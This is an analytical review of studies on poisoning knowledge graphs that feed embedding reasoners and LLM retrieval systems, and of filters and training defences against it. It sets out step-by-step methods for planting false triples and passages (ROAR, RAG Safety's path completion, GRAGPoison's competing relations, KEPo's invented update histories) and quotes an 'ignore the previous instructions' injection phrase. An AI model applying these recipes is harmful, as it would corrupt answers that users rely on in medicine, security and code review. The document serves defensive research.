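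### What 100 false triples achieved

The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the top five (HIT@5). Xi and colleagues chose answers that the clean system ranked low. For medical treatment, the pattern was a sore throat and the answer was throat lozenges. For Freebase, the queries started from the degree of Doctor of Medicine and the answer was *The Communist Manifesto*. The earlier attacks adapt the direct attack by Zhang and colleagues and the inference-pattern attack by Bhardwaj and colleagues.

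| Queries | No attack | Better of two earlier attacks | ROAR | ROAR, wrong embedding type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | Not tested |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Not tested |

The threat graph has 996,000 triples and the medical graph about 5.6 million, so 100 false ones are a tiny share of either. HIT@5 fell by only 0.01 on vulnerability and treatment queries outside the pattern. Xi and colleagues attribute ROAR's lead over the earlier attacks to its use of sample queries. Those attacks only pull the anchor and the wrong answer closer together.

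These figures are for false triples alone. ROAR can also mislead the person writing the query. For instance, a malware author can make a program show extra behaviour so that an analyst adds a misleading condition to the query. Combining the two methods raised HIT@5 on treatment queries to 0.97. A filter on triples can't remove the misleading condition, and the combined attack was less sensitive to filtering.

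### The same formula as a filter

To defend against ROAR, Xi and colleagues computed the fitness of every triple in the graph and removed a fixed percentage with the lowest scores. On vulnerability queries, the attack's HIT@5 was 0.23 lower when they removed 30% of triples than when they removed 10%.

The filter had some effect even though ROAR selects triples for high fitness. One reason is that the attacker and defender apply the formula to different vectors. The attacker uses the positions it intends the anchors to reach, while the defender uses the positions they reach in training, where true triples about Google Chrome limit how far its vector moves. The attacker's surrogate also lacks 30% of the threat graph and uses a shallower network, so a triple that fits well in the surrogate may fit less well in the real system. And because ROAR takes the top 100 candidates, the lowest-ranked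 may fit much worse than the first.

A plausibility filter trained on the poisoned graph can delete true triples before false ones. In the composition attack on Ana, two false triples about Lyon moved her two thirds of the way to the attacker's position. The false triples then score −0.07 and the true (Ana, bornIn, Porto) scores −0.15, so the filter would delete her real birthplace first. A model trained before the attack would still rank the birthplace higher, so it makes a better filter if the older graph was clean.

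The filter was also expensive. The next table shows HIT@5 for correct answers to queries that the attacker had not targeted.

| Share of triples removed | Vulnerability | Diagnosis | Freebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Raising the share of triples removed from 10% to 30% weakened the attack by 0.23 but also lowered performance on ordinary vulnerability queries by 0.21. Some of the attack's decline may not come from detecting false triples, because deleting 30% of a graph degrades the whole system, including its ability to learn the attacker's pattern. Xi and colleagues didn't report how many of the 100 false triples the filter caught or compare the filter with random deletion, so the size of this effect is unknown.

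*Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of ROAR, was less encouraging about light filtering. The researchers trained a system on the poisoned graph, removed up to 10% of the triples and trained it again. They called the improvement in resistance "marginal". Ordinary performance fell slightly on a graph of computer threats but rose slightly on a much denser graph of drugs, genes and diseases. In a dense graph, other triples can often make up for a lost one, and some deleted triples may have been errors. The researchers concluded that filtering may not suit sparse graphs.

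Neither study tested an attacker who adapted to the filter. ROAR uses fitness to reproduce the moved vectors, and it tries to avoid notice by limiting the number of triples and checking their categories. An adaptive attacker could also score each candidate with the surrogate's *unmoved* vectors and reject any in the bottom 30%. That would leave fewer candidates and probably weaken the attack, though it is unknown by how much.

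### Does it help to use a different embedding?

A defender might hope that false triples designed for one embedding will look wrong to another. Xi and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving the attacker a different type of model from the real system's. One type represents an entity as a single point, and the other uses boxes, which can enclose a set of answers. For the threat graph, the attacker prepared the triples with points while the real system used boxes. The medical graph test reversed this.

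The mismatch protected the defender more on vulnerability queries than on treatment queries. On vulnerability queries, the attack raised HIT@5 by 0.14, compared with 0.50 when the types matched. On treatment queries, it raised HIT@5 by 0.50, compared with 0.76. Xi and colleagues concluded that ROAR transfers between models, which fits the treatment result better than the vulnerability one. Each graph had only one mismatched pairing, so the difference could come from the graphs or from which side used boxes.

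Smaller differences between models offer less protection. In the 2021 study, the attacker's model was the same type as the defender's but had a different vector length and network depth. The attack on vulnerability queries raised the mean reciprocal rank of the attacker's answer by 0.48 to 0.50, compared with 0.53 in the default setting. Changing a model's size therefore gives a defender little protection. Only a few types are in common use, so an attacker could prepare triples on several of them and keep the ones that score well on all.

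ROAR's success also depends on how much of the target graph the attacker's surrogate graph contains. With half of the Freebase graph, ROAR's HIT@5 was less than 0.15 lower than with all of it, but below about 30% the attack became much weaker. Keeping a graph private may therefore help, but Xi and colleagues point out that an attacker can rebuild part of one by repeatedly querying a public interface.

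These experiments measured the attack's effect on answers but didn't test whether a filter with a different embedding catches more false triples. It plausibly would, since triples that fit the attacker's model should fit another model less closely.

### Why rare falsehoods are hard to filter

Suppose a graph has 1,000,000 triples and 100 of them are planted false ones, about the same proportion as in the ROAR test on threats. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring 10% discards 100,000 triples. Even if these include every planted triple, the operator loses 99,900 others. If the planted triples score like true ones, the filter removes only about 10 of them, along with about 99,990 others.

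Removing 10 false triples would barely weaken the attack. When Xi and colleagues varied the number of false triples, the version of ROAR that also misleads the user came close to its best performance with between 50 and 100. A filter may have to remove well over half of the planted triples to make much difference.

Sending suspicious triples to a reviewer instead of deleting them avoids losing data, but at one minute each, 100,000 triples would take one person about 42 forty-hour weeks.

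A much better detector faces the same problem. Let π be the share of triples that are false, c the share of false ones that the detector flags, and f the share of other triples that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged triples that are really false is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

In a million triples, with π = 0.0001, c = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the detector flags 90 planted triples and 9,999 others, so fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings are correct. If about 26% of the triples were wrong, as in NELL, the same detector would flag 234,000 wrong triples and 7,400 right ones, and about 97% of its warnings would be correct. Good results on ordinary extraction errors are therefore weak evidence that a detector will be useful against a few planted triples.

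Measuring c and f is difficult because researchers seldom know which triples in a real graph are wrong. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* names the lack of reliable labels as the main challenge in error detection. In an experiment, researchers can plant false triples so that they know which ones are wrong, but the result then depends on how realistic the planted triples are.

Operators can lose fewer true triples by filtering new triples before they enter the graph. If the 100 false triples arrive in a batch of 10,000, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of the batch discards at most 1,000 true triples instead of 100,000. But the filter is no better at recognising false triples, and it still catches only about 10 of them if they score like the rest.

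### Planting falsehoods on a large scale

AURA, the anti-theft scheme by Wang and colleagues, is a test of detectors on a far larger number of crafted triples. The program creates them in four steps:

1. It finds a small set of entities that touches every triple in the graph, so that a falsehood about each of them can affect the whole graph.
2. It creates false links. For each triple about a chosen entity, a link-prediction model ranks replacements for the other end, and the program takes the highest-ranked ones that differ from the original. One example makes Martin Scorsese the director of *Titanic*.
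3. It invents lookalike entities, each with a copy of a real entity's triples. In one example, James Cameron becomes the director of a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*.
4. It tries the candidates in a question-answering system and keeps the one for each chosen entity that changes the answers most.

In the second step, the owner creates plausible false triples using a plausibility score from the same type of model that could help a thief find implausible ones.

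Wang and colleagues tested the result on MetaQA, a collection of questions about films with its own graph.

| Detector | What it checks | False triples caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec check | Entities that seem not to belong together | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Structure and meaning combined | 5.5% |
| TransE, trained on the clean graph | Low plausibility scores | 19.8% |

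The TransE filter did best but still missed about four in five planted triples. A thief wouldn't have a clean graph to train it on, but an operator checking new submissions might. After this filtering, the planted triples still spoiled 82.3% of the answers the original system had got right, down from 94.7%.

AURA's falsehoods were harder to remove when they included both false links and invented entities. When Wang and colleagues used only one type, the share that survived fell as low as 60.2% in some tests. Detectors that look for structural oddities were better at finding the invented entities, and detectors that look for odd meanings were better at finding the false links.

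These results are weaker evidence about a careful attack on a live graph than they appear. The original graph had 134,741 triples, and AURA added 252,145, so about 65% of the finished graph was false. A detector that learns what is normal from that graph is trained mostly on false triples. The TransE filter avoided this problem, but Wang and colleagues didn't report how many true triples it removed. If it removed 19.8% of the true triples, as it did of the false ones, it did no better than chance. If it removed almost no true triples, a stricter cutoff might have caught many more false ones.

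A model trained on the clean graph has no vector for an invented film, so it can't score triples about that film in the usual way. The paper doesn't explain how the test dealt with this. An operator could hold back triples about unknown entities for review, but a graph meant to grow will also receive many genuine triples about new entities.

### An attacker who plans for the filter

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, came closer to testing an adaptive attacker. They wanted to make a chosen drug look relevant to a disease in a graph built from 3.8 million medical papers. A direct link between the two works well but is easy for a defender to spot. Their program, Scorpius, therefore scores each possible link separately for the damage it would do and for how well it would stay hidden, and uses both scores to choose one. The chosen link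 may not join the drug and the disease directly.

Without a defender, adding a single direct link put 64.3% of drugs in the top ten for their target disease, up from 1.9%. Yang and colleagues also tested Scorpius against a defender at three levels of strictness, with stricter levels excluding more of the graph's links. The drugs' rankings still rose substantially at the low and medium levels, but much less at the high level.

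This supports the idea that a strict filter can limit even an attacker who expects it. It also fits the ROAR results, in which the clearest reduction came when the filter removed a large part of the graph. Rare or new drugs, about which a graph holds few facts, were the most open to manipulation. Larger graphs with more entity types were more resistant.

### Language models as plausibility filters

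A language model can score triples using general knowledge instead of the graph's own patterns. *Less is More* (2025) uses one to clean graphs built from documents, dropping triples whose reliability score falls below a threshold. Unlike a rule that always removes 10% of triples, a threshold can leave a clean graph untouched. The filter is meant to catch mistakes in the documents or in the extraction, and it might well reject a triple that names a river as someone's home. But the model receives only the triple, and nothing in (Ben, citizenOf, France) shows that it is false. If the model has no information about Ben, it has no basis for rejecting the triple.

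Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) show the problem with general suspicion in *Oracle Poisoning*. They attacked a 42-million-entity graph of software code that AI agents query to learn, for example, whether a program cleans user input before passing it to a database. In one attack, false entries described a cleaning function that didn't exist, and an agent concluded that the risk seemed to be under control.

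As a defence, each model was asked to review its first answer critically and consider whether any of the data might be unreliable. In 30 trials per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the poisoned data 73.3% of the time, GPT-5-mini 96.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 every time.

Each model flagged clean data at exactly the same rate as poisoned data, so its warnings did not help distinguish the two. In the formula above, c equals f, and the share of warnings that are right equals the share of the data that is false. Reporting only the results on poisoned data would have made the check look excellent.

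Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also argue that embedding-based defences don't apply to this attack, because the agents read the graph directly without using an embedding. This rules out defences that make an embedding model more robust, but it less clearly rules out a filter, since an operator can score new triples with an embedding whatever program reads them later. The harder problem for a filter is that five of their six attacks created new entities, which a previously trained embedding can't score.

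The models did much better when the follow-up question named a specific entity and asked whether an attacker might have planted it. With that question, models working as agents with a query tool caught between 96.7% and 100% of the poisoned cases. But a defender who can name the planted entity has already found the triples the filter was supposed to find.

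## False triples in question answering over an existing graph

ROAR misled systems that find answers in a vector space. In KG-RAG, a false triple has to get past both the retriever and the language model to do any harm. *RAG Safety* tests how easily it can. The attacker can read the graph and add triples to it, but can't delete anything or see the retriever, the language model, the prompts or the system's answers. The attacker doesn't know the correct answers either. (Other attackers tamper with the question, as in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026), or with the documents behind a graph, as Chen, Li and colleagues did in *KEPo* (2026).)

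### Completing a path to the wrong answer

The attack on each question has three steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests five wrong answers that sound plausible, and a program matches each one to an entity in the graph with a similar name.
2. A second language model, trained on the graph, suggests relation paths. These are sequences of relations that might lead from the entity named in the question to an answer.
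3. The program follows each path from the question's entity and stops one step before the end. It then adds a triple that uses the path's last relation to link the entity it has reached to a wrong answer.

Suppose the question is which country Ana was born in, and GPT-4 suggests France. The relation path is bornIn followed by cityIn. The first step leads from Ana to Porto, so the attacker adds (Porto, cityIn, France). A retriever that follows the same path now finds both Portugal and France.

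The attacker adds four triples for each wrong answer, or at most 20 per question, and uses only entities and relations that the graph already contains. The researchers ran the attack on a separate extract from Freebase for each question. Each extract has about 4,200 triples, so 20 triples are less than 0.5% of it. Attacking all 1,628 test questions of WebQSP, one of the two question sets, in a single shared graph could take up to 32,560 triples. The experiments don't show how false triples for different questions would affect one another in a shared graph.

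The first step of the *RAG Safety* attack is meant to pass a type check by the language model, although no schema is involved. The researchers expected a model to reject a person's name as the answer to a question about a country, even if the retriever found a triple that supported it. *MaSS* had used the graph's type information to avoid such mismatches. The *RAG Safety* attacker doesn't know the correct answer and so can't copy its type. Instead, GPT-4 infers the type from the question, and the attacker uses it as a template for the false answer.

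### What the attack did to four systems

The four systems retrieve triples in different ways:

- RoG uses a language model trained on the graph to propose relation paths, then finds the triples that match them. The same model writes the answer.
- GCR lets a small graph-trained model write only paths that exist in the graph. A general-purpose model then chooses from the answers at the ends of those paths.
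- G-retriever selects a connected group of triples and encodes it as a vector, which it places before the text given to the language model.
- SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately and gives the best ones to a general-purpose model as text.

GCR's restriction stops the model from inventing a path, but once the attacker's triple is in the graph, the restriction permits the false path too.

The table shows the results on WebQSP, in per cent. Many questions have several correct answers, so the main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers it gives). An exact match requires all the correct answers and no others. For the baseline, the researchers took true triples about the question's entity, replaced the other entity in each with a random one, and added 20 of the resulting triples.

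| System | F1, clean | F1, random triples | F1, attack | Exact match, clean | Exact match, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 45.76 | 8.85 |
| GCR | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 44.29 | 34.52 |
| G-retriever | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | 31.88 | 25.86 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 51.29 | 27.52 |

According to the paper's text, SubgraphRAG's exact matches fell by 65% in relative terms, but the figures in the results table give a drop of 46%. The attack also lowered F1 on CWQ, a set of harder questions, from 54.86% to 36.45% for RoG, from 52.31% to 46.93% for GCR and from 49.74% to 41.82% for SubgraphRAG.

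The random triples did little damage on WebQSP. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, found something similar with newer models given 50 triples per question. Replacing all the triples that didn't lead to the answer with triples from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. A triple that doesn't lead to an answer seems to do little harm, so an attacker gains a lot by following the form of a real path.

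However, the attack mostly added wrong answers to RoG's responses without removing the correct ones. Precision fell from 74.00% to 34.16%, but recall fell only from 76.06% to 63.86%. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.61% of the questions, compared with 85.87% before. The attacker's stated goal was a response with no correct answer, and the attack achieved this for only about one more question in ten. The fall in exact matches looks much worse because one extra wrong answer is enough to lose a match.

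*RAG Safety* also measures how often the systems gave the attacker's chosen answers. On WebQSP, these made up 49.66% of RoG's answers, 27.02% of SubgraphRAG's, 13.52% of GCR's and 12.96% of G-retriever's. An attacker's answer came first for 42.75% of questions with RoG and for 14% to 19% with the other three. The study doesn't report these rates for the clean graph. GPT-4 was asked to make the attacker's answers plausible mistakes, so the systems probably give some of them even without an attack.

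### Why RoG did worst

RoG may have done worst because the attacker used the same public model to suggest relation paths that RoG uses to plan its retrieval. This made the model a nearly perfect surrogate for RoG's planner, so the attacker could complete the paths that RoG was likely to look for. The researchers still call the attack black-box because the attacker never observes the running system.

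The researchers suggest that GCR resisted better because a general-purpose model makes its final choice. They also tested RoG with six different models writing the answers, while keeping its retrieved triples the same:

| Model writing the answer | F1, clean | F1, attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.00 | 22.78 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.20 | 32.02 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.51 | 36.19 | 36% |
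| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 37.31 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69 | 33.00 | 43% |
| RoG's own model | 70.34 | 38.06 | 46% |

This comparison casts doubt on their explanation. With GPT-3.5-turbo generating the answers, RoG still lost 36% of its F1, while SubgraphRAG and GCR lost 25% and 10% with the same model. Most of the difference must therefore come from the input the model received rather than from the model.

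*RAG Safety* concludes from the same comparison that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. RoG's own model fits that conclusion, since it had the highest score before the attack and lost the most. But Llama-2, which had the lowest score before the attack, lost almost as large a share, and RoG's own model still had the best F1 afterward.

G-retriever's small loss may also be misleading. Its clean score was already low, and Lyu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *BadSKP* that systems of its type resist malicious text in a graph until an attacker also designs the poison for the vector.

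### Would a validator have caught the triples?

*RAG Safety* calls its attack stealthy because it adds few triples, deletes none and introduces no new names. The researchers didn't run a validator, so it isn't known which triples conform to the schema, though some probably do and others don't.

In a worked example, a question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. The correct answers are Spanish and four other languages of Chile. On the clean graph, RoG followed Bachelet's nationality to Chile and answered Spanish. After the attack, it retrieved seven paths, six of them false. One false path gave Bachelet German nationality and led to the answer German. The other five listed Italian as a language spoken in Chile, and Portuguese, French, German and Dutch as official languages. RoG answered Italian, German, French and Spanish,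 in that order.

All the false triples in this example have plausible types, because they link a person to a country or a country to a language. A limit of one language per country would block them, but it would also block four of the five correct answers. Nearly half of the WebQSP questions have more than one correct answer, so this problem is common. For Ana, the limit of one country per city would still reject (Porto, cityIn, France).

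An operator might still notice that Chile had gained four official languages at once, but a validator that checks each triple separately would miss it. An attacker could make the change less obvious by promoting one wrong answer instead of five, but the experiments varied only the number of triples per answer, and using more than four did little additional damage.

The attack also has a fallback that is much easier to catch. When a relation path leads nowhere in the graph, or reaches too few entities to supply four triples, the program picks a random entity as a bridge and adds the triples needed to connect it. For Ana, the path reaches only Porto, which supplies one triple for France, so the program needs bridges for the rest. If it picks Lyon, it adds (Ana, bornIn, Lyon), which passes the type check but breaks the limit of one birthplace. If it picks Ben, it adds (Ana, bornIn, Ben) and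 (Ben, cityIn, France), which both fail the type check. In a graph with thousands of entities of many kinds, most random bridges would also fail it.

The paper doesn't report how many of the added triples came from the fallback, so its results don't show how much of the damage a type check would have prevented. The check might prevent much of the damage at first, but an attacker who expected it could restrict the bridges to entities that already appear with the same relations, much as ROAR restricts its candidates. For common relations, this restriction would probably hinder the attacker very little.

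### The language model as the last filter

The retrievers in RoG and SubgraphRAG offered almost no protection, since they picked up at least one of the attacker's triples for more than 90% of questions. The language models rejected more. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave an attacker's answer to only about half of the questions for which it had retrieved one. When it accepted the attacker's answers, they usually made up a large part of the response. In the Bachelet example, RoG's model left out Portuguese and Dutch, although the retrieved paths supported both.

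*RAG Safety* suggests that a model uses its internal knowledge to reject a triple, and Canedo's experiments support this. He replaced each question's triples with those of another question and told six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that they could also use what they knew. F1 was 0.551 on questions that the model could answer without a graph, and 0.006 on the rest.

The second figure was almost bound to be low, because the swap removed the correct evidence as well as adding irrelevant triples. Canedo says that this was not a poisoning experiment. The first figure is more informative because it shows that a model can often ignore bad triples when it remembers the answer. When he told the models to use only the supplied facts, a common instruction in KG-RAG, F1 with the wrong triples fell to 0.005. He attributes this to models declining to answer, so the low score doesn't mean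 that they repeated falsehoods.

Memory helps much less when a false triple gives a specific, believable answer. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which triples and text passages disagree. They made each false triple by keeping the relation and replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, so most of the false triples should be type-correct. The prompt warned the model that its evidence might conflict.

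Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on 802 questions that could be answered from either the triples or the text alone. It gave exactly the right answers 87.28% of the time when the two sources agreed, 51.88% when only the text was false, and 32.05% when only the triples were false. All 12 models they tested lost more than half of their exact matches when the triples were false. They conclude that models tend to favour short, explicit triples over prose.

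In this part of the test, the false triples replaced the true ones, which an attacker who can only add triples couldn't do. In a second part, which is closer to such an attack, the researchers added false triples without removing any true ones. On its 430 questions, which required both sources, GPT-5.1's exact-match rate fell from 58.14% to 33.72%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the results with false triples for 11 of the 12 models. The researchers also tried a method called XoT, in which the model lists every answer that the evidence supports, explains each one, and then chooses among them. On the 802 questions, XoT raised GPT-4o's exact-match score with false triples from 32.67% to 43.14%, still about half of its score without a conflict. With false text, the score fell from 46.57% to 41.90%. XoT makes the model compare the answers but gives it no new evidence about which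 one is true.

When Wang and colleagues tested AURA, the anti-theft scheme, they also found that models answered correctly from memory in rare cases. For example, a model given two release years for a film sometimes chose the right one, even when the prompt told it to use only the retrieved triples. On WebQSP, the planted triples spoiled 95.0% of the answers that the system had previously got right, with either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues expect a private company's graph to be even more vulnerable, because a model won't have learned its contents in training.

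The code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked comes close to that case. Their attacker first queries the graph to learn its schema and naming conventions, then creates entries that match them. Nine models from three companies used a tool to query the poisoned graph. When asked directly about the planted entries, the models accepted the false security claims in all 269 valid trials. Under open-ended prompts, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%, depending on the model.

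GPT-5.1 never accepted the false data when the researchers pasted it into the prompt, but always accepted it when a tool returned it. A developer who tested the model only with pasted data would have overestimated its resistance. In another trial, an agent looked for work records that would confirm the invented cleaning function and found none. It still concluded that the code was safe, reasoning that such records don't cover every change.

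A language model can therefore catch a conforming false triple if its training covered the subject well. *RAG Safety* proposes, as future work, false triples that are more consistent with what the model learned in training. Attackers would then use the model's knowledge as a guide for writing false triples, as they already use the schema.

### Changing an answer by deleting triples

Some systems use a language model only to translate a question into SPARQL, a query language for graphs. The database then returns whatever matches the query, so no model reads the triples or corrects the answer using what it learned in training. In *LoSA*, Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made one of these systems, MST5, give wrong answers by deleting true triples, without adding any false ones.

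The attacker translates the question into SPARQL and runs the query to get the correct answer. The attacker then finds the triples that contain this answer and use a relation from the query, and deletes up to k of them. The attack succeeds only if the system then gives a different, non-empty answer.

Deleting (Porto, cityIn, Portugal) from the toy graph would leave the question of which country Porto is in without an answer. A deletion produces a wrong answer only if something else matches the query. This happens easily when the question asks for the longest river, because deleting that river's entry makes the second longest the answer. Pokharel and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks involved comparisons, several conditions at once or chains of relations.

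Pokharel and colleagues tested 208 questions. The attack worked best at k = 7, where it produced wrong answers to 33.3% of questions on DBpedia and 11.4% on Wikidata. If empty results are also counted, it disrupted about 70% of questions on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. Larger budgets produced more empty results and fewer wrong answers. They attribute Wikidata's better resistance partly to its redundancy, since other triples can often still supply the answer.

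They also checked for side effects. On questions outside the attack, F1 stayed at 0.978 with k at 7, and measures of each entity's centrality in the graph hardly changed. Validation against a schema that requires every city to have a country would detect the gap left by Porto, but no common schema requires a graph to list every river.

### Training a model to expect false triples

A defender can train the language model on corrupted triples instead of filtering the graph. *DMI-RAG*, a 2026 conference poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, describes a defence that trains three models against one another. The first makes harmless changes to a graph, such as dropping a few links. The second learns to make plausible corruptions that confuse the main model, and the main model learns to answer correctly despite them. As the main model improves, the second has to find harder corruptions.

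One part of the main model's training rewards it for preferring answers based on the clean graph over answers based on the corrupted one, which should help when a relation has the wrong meaning. The other part teaches it to distinguish harmless changes in the graph's structure from harmful ones.

The researchers corrupted 30% of the graph with equal shares of added links, deleted links and altered relations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, exact matches fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative loss of 13.9%. The best competing defence fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, a relative loss of 29.9%, and a model with ordinary training lost 49.0%. The competition between the models seems to matter most, because removing it lowered exact match by 8.3 points, more than removing any other part.

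Corrupting 30% of a *RAG Safety* extract would change more than 1,200 triples, while the *RAG Safety* attack uses 20. But that much noise isn't necessarily harder to resist than a few triples that all lead to a chosen answer. The poster gives no results for the second kind of attack. It cites PoisonedRAG as proof that adding five to ten triples per question can change an answer, but PoisonedRAG adds passages of text, not triples.

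Fei and colleagues also tested three adaptive attackers who knew the whole defence. One aimed its corruptions at the first part of the training, one made only small changes, and one attacked both parts together. They report that all three failed, because a corruption that evades one part becomes easier for the other to detect. In the first test the detection rate stayed at 100%. Most of the studies here ignore adaptive attackers, so this is an improvement, but the poster doesn't define the detection rate or report how often the model flags clean triples. A model that flagged everything would also score 100%, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues.

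## False statements written for graphs that are built from text

An attacker who can insert triples directly, as in *RAG Safety*, controls exactly what enters the graph. In GraphRAG, the attacker only writes sentences, and a language model extracts triples from them. This step often works like a validator, though it wasn't designed as one. Some false statements never become triples, and others become triples that the system seldom retrieves. Later attackers rewrote their false statements to get through each step. Comparing the results before and after these rewrites comes close to directly testing whether a check can serve as a template for false statements that pass it.

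Before the attacks on question answering, Yang and colleagues faced the same problem with Scorpius, their 2024 attack on a graph built from medical papers. They had to write a paper abstract from which an extraction program would produce the link they had chosen.

### How text becomes a graph

According to *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Microsoft's GraphRAG cuts documents into chunks and uses a language model to list the entities and relations in each one. It merges the results into one graph, so two mentions of Porto become a single entity. It then divides the graph into communities, or clusters of closely linked entities, and summarizes each one. A global search ranks the summaries by relevance to a question. A local search starts from the entities most relevant to the question and collects the information around them in the graph.

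A false statement can fail at several points. If a passage states no relation between two things, extraction produces no triples. If it uses names that the graph doesn't contain, its triples stay disconnected from the rest of the graph after merging. Even a triple about an entity already in the graph may have so few links that the search ranks it last. Like a plausibility score, these steps favour statements that resemble the rest of the collection.

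### Why an attack on plain retrieval lost its effect

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, is the usual baseline. It targets systems that retrieve passages from documents without building a graph. The attacker adds a few passages per question, often five. When the attacker can't see the retriever, each passage begins with the question, which makes it look highly relevant, and continues with text supporting the wrong answer.

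Chen and colleagues explain why this format works poorly on a graph. The opening question gets the passage retrieved, but extraction drops the question because it states no fact. The rest of the passage produces a few triples with weak links to the existing graph, and these tend to form a small, separate community that ranks low. Commands hidden in a document ("ignore the previous instructions") work even less well, since they usually contain no entities to extract.

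Chen and colleagues tested this on stories, cancer guidelines and MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent. CorruptRAG is another attack on plain retrieval. LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 are alternatives to Microsoft's system, and KEPo is Chen and colleagues' own attack, in its single-target version.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
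|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 |

PoisonedRAG lost about half of its success under GraphRAG's local search and nearly seven eighths under global search. A few false triples can hardly change the summary of a large community, which may be why global search resisted every attack better. (For GraphRAG, Chen and colleagues used a simplified open-source version, whose global search differs from Microsoft's.)

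The CorruptRAG column shows that it beat PoisonedRAG on every graph system, although neither was written for graphs and CorruptRAG used one passage per question where PoisonedRAG used five. Some of PoisonedRAG's loss must therefore come from its own peculiar format rather than from the graph.

Other studies also disagree on how large the loss is. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* reports an average success rate of 70.4% for PoisonedRAG against GraphRAG. Each of its graphs came from a single document of 40,000 to 95,000 words, with 20 to 30 questions per document, and a handful of false passages makes up a larger share of a small collection. The scoring differed too. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer supported the attacker's claim and didn't conflict with anything else the model wrote, so a response that mentioned both answers would count as a failure.

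### Competing relations and supporting relations

*GraphRAG under Fire* reported the same resistance to crude poisoning and presented an attack, GRAGPoison, that uses the graph's structure. Plain retrieval treats each question separately, so an attacker has to write passages for each one, but in a graph many questions depend on the same relation.

In the toy graph, one question might ask in which country Ana was born, another which country's laws bind a landlord in Porto, and a third which currency Porto's shops used in 1990. All three pass through (Porto, cityIn, Portugal). GRAGPoison looks for such shared relations and proceeds as follows:

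1. It injects a competing relation, such as (Porto, cityIn, France), which offers a wrong turn to every question that passes through Porto.
2. It adds supporting relations around the false one. If other statements have Porto governed from Paris, the false link to France is no longer isolated, and a search that favours well-connected entities is more likely to return it.
3. It embeds these relations in a coherent narrative, so that the extracting model has complete statements to work with and the answering model has a reason to prefer the false one.

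Each part of the new attack addresses a point where PoisonedRAG failed. The new attack succeeded on up to 98% of questions. It needed less than 68% as much poisoned text as earlier attacks because one false relation could affect the answers to several questions.

Chen and colleagues' much lower figures for GRAGPoison come from their re-implementation, which used one poisoned text per target. The figures probably understate the attack's effectiveness, which depends on sharing relations and building up support for them. They do suggest that a single competing relation with little support is no better than CorruptRAG's plain assertion.

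An ordinary schema that limits each city to one country would reject (Porto, cityIn, France), as it did when an attacker inserted that triple directly. But the limit only works if the graph has a fixed cityIn relation, and a language model that extracts relations from prose may describe the same link in many ways. "Porto is administered by France" contradicts the recorded fact without using cityIn, so a validator that counts values of cityIn would not flag it.

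The most effective defence was to label each text with the credibility of its source, which cut GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7% in *GraphRAG under Fire*. The attack still often worked because the system retrieved the labelled text anyway and the model could still rely on it.

### A false fact presented as an update

The most important part of GRAGPoison's narrative was the claim that the false relation is more recent than the true one. KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) bases its whole attack on that claim.

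The attacker can add text to sources that the system will read, such as public web pages, and can ask the system questions, but cannot see its documents, graph or models. The attacker first asks the target question and records the true answer. A language model then writes a short history that starts with an invented earlier state, moves to the true fact, and ends with the false one as the latest development. Dates and a plausible-sounding authority support the false fact. For Ben, the history would include his true Portuguese citizenship and end with him giving it up for French citizenship.

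The true fact uses names and relations that the graph already holds, so including it leads merging to attach the new triples to the right community. It also removes the contradiction, because a change of citizenship is an ordinary event and the conflict rule can't distinguish Ben's invented history from a real emigrant's. His birthplace would be a harder target because it can't change, so an attacker would have to present the false one as a correction.

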